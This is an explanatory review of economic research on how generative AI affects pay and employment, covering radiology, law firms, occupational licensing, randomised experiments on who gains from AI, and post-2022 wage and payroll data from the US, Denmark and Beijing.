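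Radiologists kept their expert task, interpreting scans, and got help with it. The theory would predict lower pay if machines had taken over that task, but most of the software only marked suspicious areas or put urgent scans first, and a radiologist still had to sign the report. Mousa adds that radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, and that hospitals order more scans when they become faster and cheaper.

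Radiologists' pay might have risen even without AI, since an ageing population needs more scans and limited training places restrict how many new radiologists can qualify. The case shows that experts can keep high pay for years after software begins to match them on parts of their work, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if hospitals could use AI reports that no doctor had signed.

### Tasks within a law firm

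Generative AI can already search case law, summarise documents and draft contracts. These are among the more expert tasks in some law firm jobs and the less expert tasks in others. The table applies Autor and Thompson's distinction to three roles. Its last column gives predictions rather than measured effects.

| Role | Tasks AI can take over | Tasks that remain | Expected effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
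| Partner | Reading long documents, routine correspondence | Advising clients, negotiating, winning business, taking responsibility | Rises, because the lost tasks are inexpert for a partner |
| Junior associate | Legal research, document review, first drafts | Checking the AI's work, assisting partners | Falls, because these tasks justify much of an associate's pay |
| Paralegal | Sorting files, checking citations, filling in standard forms | Dealing with courts and clients, handling exceptions | Unclear, because AI also opens up new tasks |

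Paralegals, who support lawyers but cannot practise law themselves, could gain or lose from AI. It can do much of their work, but Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that it can also let them produce documents that used to require an attorney. They would then compete with junior associates. The pay gap between paralegals and associates could narrow, while the gap between both groups and partners could widen.

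The partners' gain also depends on how the firm charges. If it bills by the hour, using software for an associate's research leaves it with fewer hours to sell. If it charges a fixed fee, it keeps the savings until competitors offer a lower price. Most American states allow only lawyers to own law firms, so the savings go to partners, partly as a return on ownership that wage data would miss.

### How far AI could lower entry barriers

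Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how many more people could qualify for each occupation with the help of generative AI. They had a language model rate the expertise that 19,265 tasks require, with and without an AI assistant, and removed the tasks that AI could do alone. They then calculated the share of the workforce with enough expertise for the remaining tasks. For the average occupation, this share grew by 11 percentage points.

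University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers have the same exposure to AI, but their pools of potential workers grow by different amounts. The pool for teaching assistants grows by almost 30 percentage points, because AI can take over expert tasks such as grading. The pool for aerospace engineers hardly grows, because AI mostly takes over their record-keeping and few people have nearly enough expertise to do the rest.

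In the extension of their model that uses retraining times, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. Everything else, including productivity and the set of tasks, stays the same. The table shows the long-run change in pay for the groups that contain the four occupations.

| Occupational group | Change in pay from easier entry alone |
|---|---|
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | −17% |
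| Legal support workers, including paralegals | −7% |
| Health practitioners, including doctors and nurses | −1% |
| Motor vehicle operators, including taxi drivers | +4% |

Lawyers' pay falls because their number rises by 136 percent, or 1.1 million people. Drivers' pay rises because some of them leave for better jobs. Easier entry therefore narrows the pay gap between lawyers and drivers. But the calculation excludes any increase in what lawyers can produce, as well as driverless cars, which could easily cancel the drivers' gain.

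The model treats doctors and nurses as a single group, so it does not count a nurse becoming a doctor as a change of occupation. The results therefore leave out the move that is central to the argument about AI diagnosis, and the small change for health practitioners does not mean that doctors are safe.

The figure for lawyers depends heavily on how the model treats legal barriers. Its formula for the cost of changing occupation is

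cost = (difficulty of leaving the old occupation + barrier to entering the new one) × retraining time

Hosseini and Lichtinger set the barriers to match how often Americans actually move between occupations, so licensing affects their results. But the formula multiplies the barrier by the retraining time. If AI cuts retraining from three years to two, the modeled cost of entry falls by a third, even if the law still requires three years of law school. At roughly 40,000 graduates a year, American law schools would need more than 25 years to train 1.1 million people, even if no lawyer retired. The estimate is better understood as what might happen if licensing adapted to AI than as a forecast under present rules.

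Hosseini and Lichtinger urge caution because nobody can yet check a language model's estimates of how much easier AI makes each task. Their estimated retraining times, however, agree reasonably well with a separate measure of the skill gaps between occupations, with a correlation of 0.49.

### Licences and liability

A licence can reverse the effect of a tool on pay. Suppose AI makes legal drafting 20 percent more productive, and the simple formula from Hosseini and Lichtinger's model applies with a demand elasticity of 2 and an ε of 1. If the tool also lets in willing newcomers equal to 30 percent of the workforce, lawyers' pay falls by 3.3 percent. If the law keeps those newcomers out, pay rises by 6.7 percent. The licence lets existing lawyers keep part of a gain that would otherwise have gone to newcomers and clients.

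American states generally forbid nonlawyers from selling legal advice. A paralegal with excellent software may draft a will under a lawyer's supervision, but usually cannot open a competing business that advises clients on wills. The software makes the paralegal more capable, but the lawyer still decides how much of the fee to share. A nurse practitioner who needs a doctor's approval to prescribe is in a similar position.

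Liability can keep people out of an occupation even where licensing does not. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Courts hold the lawyer responsible even when software wrote the text, so clients pay partly for someone who will answer for mistakes. Hospitals have the same reason to want a radiologist's signature on a report. Only a licensed expert can provide that signature, and it may stay valuable after the work itself has become easy.

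A licence stops rivals from selling a service, but it does not stop customers from using AI to do the work themselves. When someone drafts a simple contract with a chatbot, lawyers lose business. This would lower lawyers' pay and help clients, but it would not create better-paid work for paralegals or anyone else. Patients have less freedom to replace doctors this way, because they cannot write their own prescriptions.

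Companies can also find other ways to enter a restricted market, as Uber did in London by signing up private hire drivers instead of black-cab drivers. Driverless taxi companies go further by obtaining permission for their cars and taking responsibility for accidents themselves. An AI company could try the same in medicine by accepting liability for its diagnoses, though it would still need regulators' consent. The income doctors lost might then go to the company rather than to nurses.

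Licensing also protects the public, and opening a profession could harm patients or clients if newcomers trusted a faulty tool. Kleiner and his co-authors found no harm from looser prescribing rules, but they studied nurses with years of advanced training, so their result is little evidence that people whose only qualification is access to AI would be safe.

The rules are strictest in some of the best-paid occupations. If that continues, tools that simplify expert work will bring competition to low-paid jobs sooner than to medicine or law. The pay gap between them will then widen, even if AI is equally good at the tasks in all these occupations.

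## Experiments on who gains from AI within the same job

The effect of a new tool is hard to isolate in a case study because other things change at the same time. In an experiment, researchers give the tool to some people at random, so that people with and without it otherwise differ only by chance. Most experiments with AI compare how much weaker and stronger performers improve. They usually measure output, such as the quality of a report, rather than pay.

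### A business problem with and without AI

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a typical office task. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to find the cause in a report with text, a chart and a table, then write a reply proposing a solution. About half could use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

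The 520 less educated participants had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further degree. The other 654 had completed more than half. After the task, everyone answered questions without AI about the same business problem. The table shows average scores in standard deviations, measured from the average of less educated participants who did the task without AI.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
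|---|---|---|---|
| Task without AI | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Later questions, for those who had worked without AI | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Later questions, for those who had worked with AI | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the education gap on the task, and the remaining gap of 0.14 could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it.

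The scoring may make the groups look slightly more equal than they were. With AI, 21 percent of the more educated group and 13 percent of the less educated group scored at least 9.75 out of 10, which left them almost no room to score higher. The more educated group also saved more time with AI, about 1.5 minutes compared with 1.0, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The chat records help explain the result. Of the participants who used the assistant, 64 percent pasted its full text into their reply, and less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated participants gave the assistant more detailed instructions and more often mixed its text with their own. The assistant thus made the task simpler, but some skill still helped.

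Part of the gap between more and less educated participants returned when they could no longer use the assistant. Less educated participants who had used AI answered the later questions slightly better than those who had not, so they had not simply relied on the assistant's answers. But the benefit was much smaller than during the task. Among participants who got a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task wrote replies as good as those of people who spent longer, though they scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on the later questions. Participants chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have caused the whole difference.

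Most other experiments compare workers at the same employer, who were selected for similar abilities. Cruces and colleagues compare people who would often hold different jobs, so the gap they measure is closer to the one that matters for national inequality. Their result suggests that AI could help less educated people do some office work, but they did not test whether an employer would hire such people for it.

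### A rollout to support agents

The best-known evidence from a real workplace comes from a staggered rollout, in which a company gave a tool to different employees at different times. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received an AI assistant. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* gives an earlier count of about 1,300 agents who received it.

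The assistant increased the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, reports a gain of around 30 percent for less skilled and less experienced agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did about as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

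The assistant was trained on millions of earlier conversations, including those of the company's best agents. It could therefore suggest good answers to novices, while the best agents mostly saw suggestions they already knew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found evidence that agents learned from the tool and wrote more fluent English.

A rollout is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the agents who got the tool first may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their progress. But the agents were doing their ordinary jobs with real customers, while Cruces's participants spent about 20 minutes on an invented problem.

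### Early findings of levelling

The first experiments with chatbots also found that weaker performers gained most. Cruces and colleagues summarise three of them:

| Study | People and work | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang (2023) | 444 professionals with degrees, writing tasks | Quality rose by about 0.45 standard deviations, and people worked faster | People whose first piece of work was weaker |
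| Dell'Acqua and co-authors (first released in 2023) | 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group | 12 percent more tasks completed, 25 percent faster | Weaker half: quality up 43 percent, compared with 17 percent for the stronger half |
| Cui and co-authors | 4,867 software developers at work | 26 percent more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

Noy and Zhang ran their study soon after ChatGPT's release. Both the models and people's experience with them have changed greatly since, so these studies are now mainly useful as a record of how early chatbots affected people who had hardly used them.

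Later evidence on programmers is less consistent. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniotti and co-authors, who used data on more than 160,000 software developers and found that productivity gains went mostly to experienced developers, while early-career developers benefited little. That study did not assign AI at random, so it does not overturn the experiments by Cui and co-authors, but it is a reason not to assume that AI always helps novice programmers most.

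### Experiments in which stronger performers gained more

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. Owners chosen at random could ask for advice from an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, but had to decide for themselves what to do with the advice.

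The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue and profit. The assistant lowered results by almost 10 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have raised them by more than 15 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing well. If both estimates are right, the ratio of the stronger group's results to the weaker group's grew by about 28 percent.

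Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In a later summary for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and his co-authors say the weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to filter it out.

In *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* (2024), Kim and co-authors found a similar but smaller difference among investors. LeCompte summarises the study in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*. The researchers used a questionnaire to divide participants into sophisticated and unsophisticated investors. Some participants read transcripts of calls in which companies discuss their earnings, and others read summaries of the calls by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The calls came from 200 American-listed companies between 2010 and 2022, with the names removed. Participants predicted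 whether each company's earnings would rise and divided an imaginary $1,000 between two companies and cash.

Summaries written for the reader's level made sophisticated investors' earnings forecasts 18 percent more accurate and unsophisticated investors' forecasts 7 percent more accurate, compared with reading the transcripts. According to MIT News, the sophisticated investors received more technical summaries than the unsophisticated investors did, so part of the difference may come from what the simpler summaries left out.

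Speaking is harder to hand over to a chatbot than writing. For *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) held debating competitions for 142 students at two Spanish universities. After a first round without AI, half of the students got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for the later rounds. Students debated one-on-one for or against policies such as rent control, with five minutes of speaking time each. Three expert judges, who didn't know the purpose of the study, scored every debate from a recording.

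ChatGPT had no clear effect on the average score. It raised the scores of students with merit scholarships by 11.8 percent. Other students' scores rose by 1.5 percent, which could be due to chance. Students who had scored in the top half in the first round also gained, while those in the bottom half did not.

ChatGPT raised scholarship holders' scores for evidence, rhetoric, rebuttals and overall strength of argument by 1.4 to 1.9 points out of 10. Other students improved only in the clarity of their position, by 0.2 points. Roldán-Monés suggests that ChatGPT helped the other students structure a speech but not tell good material from bad.

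Only about 21 students held scholarships, and about nine of them had ChatGPT, so a few unusual students could have produced much of the result. Without ChatGPT, scholarship holders scored about the same as other students (30.2 points out of 50, compared with 30.5), so ChatGPT opened a new gap between the two groups. The comparison based on first-round scores is better evidence that ChatGPT can widen an existing gap.

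Roldán-Monés argues that weaker performers can catch up when they can copy an AI's answer, as in many writing tasks, but not when they have to adapt it to an unpredictable situation. This fits most of the studies. Cruces's participants could submit the assistant's text as their own work, whereas the debaters, investors and shop owners could use AI only to prepare for tasks they then did themselves.

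### Why the results differ

Benzell and Myers (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. They list ten experiments and natural experiments. AI narrowed the output gap between workers in seven of them, including the study of Yokohama taxi drivers, and widened it in the studies of business owners, investors and debaters. In their model, the effect on the gap depends on whether people who are good at one task in a job are also good at the others, and on how good the tool is compared with each worker.

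The simplest version of the model has a job with two tasks:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

A worker uses a tool only if it is better than they are. If a tool can do task 1, its level replaces the worker's skill at that task whenever it is higher:

output = √(the larger of the worker's skill and the tool's level at task 1 × skill at task 2)

Suppose one worker has skill levels of 4 and 8 at the two tasks, and another has 1 and 2. The skills are positively correlated because the same person is better at both. The table shows what happens as a tool for task 1 improves.

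| Level of the tool at task 1 | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 2.00 | 3.66 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

At first, only the weaker worker uses the tool, so the gap narrows. Once the tool's level passes 4, both workers use it and differ only at task 2. The stronger worker is better at that task, so each improvement in the tool adds more to that worker's output. At level 9, the gap is as large as it was without the tool, and at level 16 it is larger.

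The ratio of the two workers' outputs, by contrast, falls from 4 to 2 and stays there, because every further improvement raises both outputs by the same percentage. Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the gap, so they conclude that it eventually rises. If pay were proportional to output, the 90-10 ratio and the Gini coefficient would follow the output ratio and not rise again. Their warning that inequality can fall and then rise therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

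It also depends on how well strength at one task can make up for weakness at another. In an extreme case of their general model, output would equal the smaller of the two skills, and the stronger worker would start with an output of 4 and the weaker with 1. A tool at level 4 would cut the ratio of the workers' outputs from 4 to 2, but a tool at level 16 would bring it back to 4 because task 2 would then limit both workers' output.

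The pattern changes when each worker is better at a different task, for example when one has skills of 4 and 1 on the two tasks and the other has 1 and 2.

| Tool | Worker with 4 and 1 | Worker with 1 and 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| Level 2 at task 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Level 2 at task 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Level 4 at task 1 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 0.83, in favour of the second worker |

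A tool for task 2 helps only the first worker, who was already producing more, so the gap in output more than doubles. A tool for task 1 helps the second worker overtake the first. An experiment that measured only the spread of output could show a small change even though the two workers had swapped places.

The same tool could therefore narrow the gap in one workforce and widen it in another, even if the work is equally difficult in both. This is mainly where Benzell and Myers disagree with the view they quote from *The Economist*, that AI helps weaker performers with simple work and stronger performers with complex work.

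They find some support for the first example in American test scores. Among 1,618 people with jobs, scores in mathematics and verbal reasoning had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. If most office skills are correlated in this way, a tool that outperforms weak workers but not strong ones should narrow the gap between them, as most early experiments found. But the researchers expect the gap to widen again as tools overtake the best workers. The debaters used GPT-3.5 and Cruces's participants used GPT-4.1, so the results of either study, even if correct, may not hold for newer models.

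Skills that are positively correlated in the population could be negatively correlated among colleagues. If a firm hires only people who produce about the same overall, anyone who is unusually good at one task must be worse at another, or a more demanding firm would have hired them. In Benzell and Myers's version of this argument, everyone in a firm produces exactly the same amount, so there is no output gap for AI to narrow. Output does vary within real firms, as the large differences between support agents show, so it is unclear how often the correlation turns negative.

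The model does not explain all three exceptions. Benzell and Myers assume that people know when a tool is better than they are, so in their model access to AI can never make anyone less productive. But the weaker business owners in Kenya did worse with it. Benzell and Myers acknowledge this problem and suggest treating the skill of using AI as a separate task. They did not test their explanation on the ten studies, which would require measuring each person's skill at each task, and the tool's, before giving people the tool.

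If AI could do both tasks better than anyone, the two workers' output would be equal. But Benzell and Myers caution that this happens only because the workers' job has no other tasks. In a real job, workers would still differ in how well they did the tasks AI could not do.

### Why equal output need not mean equal pay

In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger accepts that AI raised weaker performers' output most in several experiments, but questions whether this reduces inequality. The experiments hold fixed most of the factors that determine how output affects pay: who has which job, what the job includes, what customers pay, whom firms hire and what wages they offer.

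Output and pay can diverge widely, as they did in Cruces's experiment. The researchers ranked participants against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. In each of these four groups, the top third received about $18 in supermarket gift cards, the middle third received half that and the bottom third received nothing. The four groups therefore earned about the same on average, even though their average scores differed by more than a standard deviation. The researchers chose this payment rule partly for fairness, but many employers also pay in ways that do not track individual output.

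If a company pays all its support agents the same hourly wage, there is no pay gap between them for AI to narrow. The company gains from the extra output, at least until competition forces it to lower its prices or raise wages. If a company instead pays more for experience, AI may weaken its reason to do so, since novices with the tool can match agents who have been there for months. The pay gap would then narrow because experienced agents earned less, without any raise for novices.

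Prices affect incomes even when workers earn exactly what they produce. Suppose half the workers in an industry have a skill of 4 at task 1 and 8 at task 2, the other half have skills of 1 and 2, and all sell their output at the same price. A tool that performs task 1 at level 4 raises total output by 20 percent, and the price has to fall for customers to buy it all.

| Case | Stronger worker's pay | Weaker worker's pay |
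|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 5.66 | 1.41 |
| With the tool, price unchanged | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| With the tool, demand elasticity of 2 | 5.16 | 2.58 |
| With the tool, demand elasticity of 0.5 | 3.93 | 1.96 |

The pay ratio is 2 in every case with the tool, so an experiment would correctly predict pay inequality within this industry. But it would show no loss for the stronger worker, who produces as much as before but earns 9 or 31 percent less. If demand is inelastic, the industry's total pay also falls by 17 percent. If both groups already earned less than most people, the loss could increase national inequality even though the pay gap between the two groups had narrowed.

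Hiring can also change the result. If support agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour and customers don't bring more problems, the company needs 13 percent fewer hours of work. It could hire fewer novices, the group whose output rose most in the study, which would keep people with little experience out of the job. Or it could replace expensive veterans with novices who use AI, which would open the job to inexperienced people. The measured gain in output would be the same in both cases.

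AI can raise one person's pay at a colleague's expense when employers reward rank, as in promotions and sales contests. In the debating competition, students with ChatGPT appeared to win more often against students without it, though the difference could be due to chance. When both had it, neither had an advantage. An experiment that gives a tool to half of the participants can therefore overstate what they would gain if everyone had it.

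A job also includes more than one task. Suppose the business problem in Argentina made up a quarter of a job, and more educated workers had the same lead of 0.55 standard deviations in the other three-quarters. AI that helped only with the business problem would reduce the average gap from 0.55 to 0.45, or by about 19 percent, compared with 75 percent for the business problem alone. Employers may also value what people can do without AI, where the education gap remained. Outside an experiment, some groups may use AI much less than others.

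The Kenyan experiment comes closest to measuring income, since the profit of a small business is largely what its owner earns. This makes its finding of a wider gap, rather than a narrower one, notable. Even profit is an imperfect guide to what would happen if every owner had the assistant, because they might mostly take customers from one another, like taxi drivers who all use the same tool to find passengers.

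## Wage and employment data since 2022

Wage and employment records show whom firms hire, what they pay and which jobs people can get, all of which the experiments hold fixed. Economists can use ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the starting date for comparing occupations highly exposed to AI with those that have little exposure. But interest rates and remote work also changed in those years, and every occupation had access to AI. The studies therefore measure how workers in exposed occupations fared relative to others, and most can't establish that AI caused the difference.

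### Who is exposed and who uses AI

Exposure generally rises with education and pay. Several studies rank occupations using scores from Eloundou and co-authors (2024), who estimated which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. In the least exposed fifth of this ranking, college graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in each occupation, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that women tend to work in more exposed occupations than men.

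Actual use follows a similar pattern. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. By the last round, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The table gives four-round averages for some of the occupations with the highest and lowest rates of use.

| Occupation | Share who use generative AI at work |
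|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 81% |
| Chief executives | 80% |
| Personal financial advisors | 80% |
| Market research analysts | 79% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 14% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 11% |
| Licensed practical nurses (who have less training than registered nurses) | 10% |
| Receptionists | 8% |

Exposure scores predict AI use only loosely, accounting for between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than their exposure would suggest, perhaps because they have weaker computer skills or handle confidential data. Equitable Growth's summary of the survey, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, reports that about 71 percent of special education teachers and 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly double what the scores predict.

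Workers in occupations with similar exposure to AI and similar use of it can fare differently. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a report from the investment firm Apollo, gives figures for programmers and market research analysts, who use AI at nearly the same rate. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of programmers fell by 17 percent and their real pay by 6 percent, while the number of market research analysts rose by 8 percent and their real pay by 2 percent. As Autor and Thompson's theory implies, the outcome also depends on whether AI takes over the expert or the inexpert tasks.

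Low reported use of AI in an occupation doesn't mean its jobs are safe. If a company replaces its receptionists with an AI phone system, no receptionist will report using it.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together these firms have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The August 2026 edition of the study sorts occupations into fifths by exposure and compares employment with its level in November 2022.

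| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, other three fifths | about +10% |
| Ages 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

If young workers' employment in the exposed jobs had also grown by 10 percent, it would stand at 110 percent of its 2022 level instead of 89 percent. The shortfall is 19 percent (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10), compared with 15 percent in July 2025.

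About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Some of the people who took the less exposed jobs might otherwise have entered exposed ones. Each of them adds to the gap twice, by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in less exposed ones. If they accounted for all the growth, the shortfall in exposed jobs would be closer to 11 percent.

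Firms have mostly cut hiring rather than dismissed workers. After 2022, workers of all ages left their employers less often, and among young workers the rate of leaving fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The decline in hiring therefore mainly affects people looking for a first job, who do not appear in payroll records until they are hired.

### Automating and complementary use

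Brynjolfsson and colleagues also test whether it matters how people use AI. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the AI automates the user's work or complements it. Where automating use was one standard deviation more common, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero above 40. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but where it was one standard deviation more common, employment at ages 41 to 49 grew by about 2 points more.

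The age pattern may arise because AI is better at codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, than at tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. The study measures codified knowledge mainly by the education an occupation requires, and tacit knowledge mainly by the required experience and on-the-job training. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, only the relationship for older workers remains, so the one for young workers may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

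Bick and colleagues question measures based on conversations because the software that classifies them usually has no information on the user's occupation. As a result, it assigns too many conversations to general tasks. It classed more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer who edits a contract could be counted as an editor. This problem weakens the evidence on automating use more than it weakens the 19 percent figure, which relies on the scores from Eloundou and co-authors.

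### How much of the gap is due to AI

Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to exposure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for some of those differences. The table shows their adjusted estimates of how much less employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Differences accounted for | Gap in employment growth |
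|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Suitability for remote work | 15 points |
| Share of college graduates | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, because the occupations they affect most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Remote work explains a little of the gap in this analysis, but Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much more.

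Controlling for education halves the gap. If graduates' job prospects worsened for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI harms young graduates because their education taught them codified knowledge, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect.

Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also began to fall relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT was released. It rose by about 13 points in relative terms during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The fall reversed the pandemic gain and left relative employment about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The decline continued after interest rates had peaked.

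ADP's clients also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration. The evidence for an effect on young office workers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for 19 percent as a national figure.

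### Steady pay in the payroll data

Base pay changed far less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it grew at similar rates in more and less exposed jobs, at every age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure.

The payroll data only partly fit Autor and Thompson's theory, which predicts lower pay and perhaps more entrants in jobs such as junior software engineering. The data instead show fewer entrants and steady pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may have removed expert tasks in some jobs and inexpert tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay. Alternatively, employers may adjust hiring before pay. The data also cover only base pay, so they could miss changes in bonuses and shares, which are largest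 in the well-paid exposed jobs.

### Lower pay in American business services

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found clear effects on pay in information, finance, real estate and business services, the industries where office work is most common. It uses a government survey of employers and data from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and job advertisements. The table shows how jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure changed after 2022, relative to jobs at the 10th.

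| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Employment | No clear change |
| Pay in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, all levels, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay, junior positions, 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay, mid-level positions, 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay, senior positions, 2026 | −1.8%, which could be due to chance |
| Yearly rate of moving straight to another job, average since 2022 | −2.8 points, or 29% fewer moves |

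The 2026 figures cover only the first half of the year.

Azar and colleagues suggest that AI may be starting to reverse the long rise in the rewards for skilled work, which could make pay more equal. But clerks and bank tellers are also highly exposed, so lower pay in exposed jobs doesn't always mean lower pay at the top. Within firms, the gap between senior and junior pay widens. In Azar and colleagues' data, typical starting pay is about 2.8 times as high in senior positions as in junior ones. Cutting junior pay by 7.5 percent and senior pay by 1.8 percent would raise that ratio to about 3.0.

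Junior does not mean young here. Among people in junior positions, those over 40 had the largest estimated loss.

The fall in moves between employers helps explain how pay could drop without job losses. People often get a raise by moving, or by threatening to. Azar and colleagues estimate how strongly higher pay discourages people from leaving. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, 1 percent higher advertised pay used to cut the chance of leaving by about 5.2 percent, and after ChatGPT's release by only 2.9 percent. A standard formula converts this elasticity into the margin that an employer can keep:

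(what one more worker adds to revenue − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ (2 × elasticity)

On these numbers, the margin rises from about 10 percent of the wage to 17 percent. Azar and colleagues treat this as an illustration rather than a measurement. If the figures are roughly right, part of what exposed workers lose goes to their employers rather than to other workers, and a comparison of wages alone would not show this.

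The estimates are sensitive to method. For the government survey, the researchers weighted the jobs so that more and less exposed ones would be comparable in other respects. Without that weighting, the average effect on pay is only about a quarter as large, though still distinguishable from zero. The advertised pay is more convincing than Revelio's starting pay, which is partly estimated from features such as job title, firm and location.

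### Denmark and Beijing

Danish evidence suggests smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) use administrative records to study early use of AI chatbots. In the 2025 edition of their paper, titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they found no clear effect on earnings or hours, in contrast to the large productivity gains in experiments.

The Danish study uses data on actual AI adoption instead of exposure scores, which predict use poorly. But people and firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect pay. Competition can also spread AI's effects to those who don't use it, which would make adopters and others look alike. Comparing workers' earnings can also miss people who were never hired. Small effects on Danish earnings are therefore compatible with fewer openings for young Americans, but they are harder to reconcile with a 5 to 11 percent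 fall in pay.

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. It measured each neighbourhood's exposure to generative AI from its 2018 advertisements, which predate ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by about 14 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to less exposed neighbourhoods. The fall was clear in 2023, but the smaller fall in 2024 could be due to chance.

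Employers in exposed neighbourhoods tend to advertise for more educated workers, so the fall narrowed a pay gap within the city. The study also found that extra schooling raised pay by less (a lower return to education) where exposure was higher. The researchers attribute this to AI making skilled tasks easier while graduates continued to crowd into the same districts. But the link between exposure and the return to education is a correlation over the whole period. When they tested whether the return fell in exposed neighbourhoods after ChatGPT's release, the estimate pointed to a fall but could easily be due to chance.

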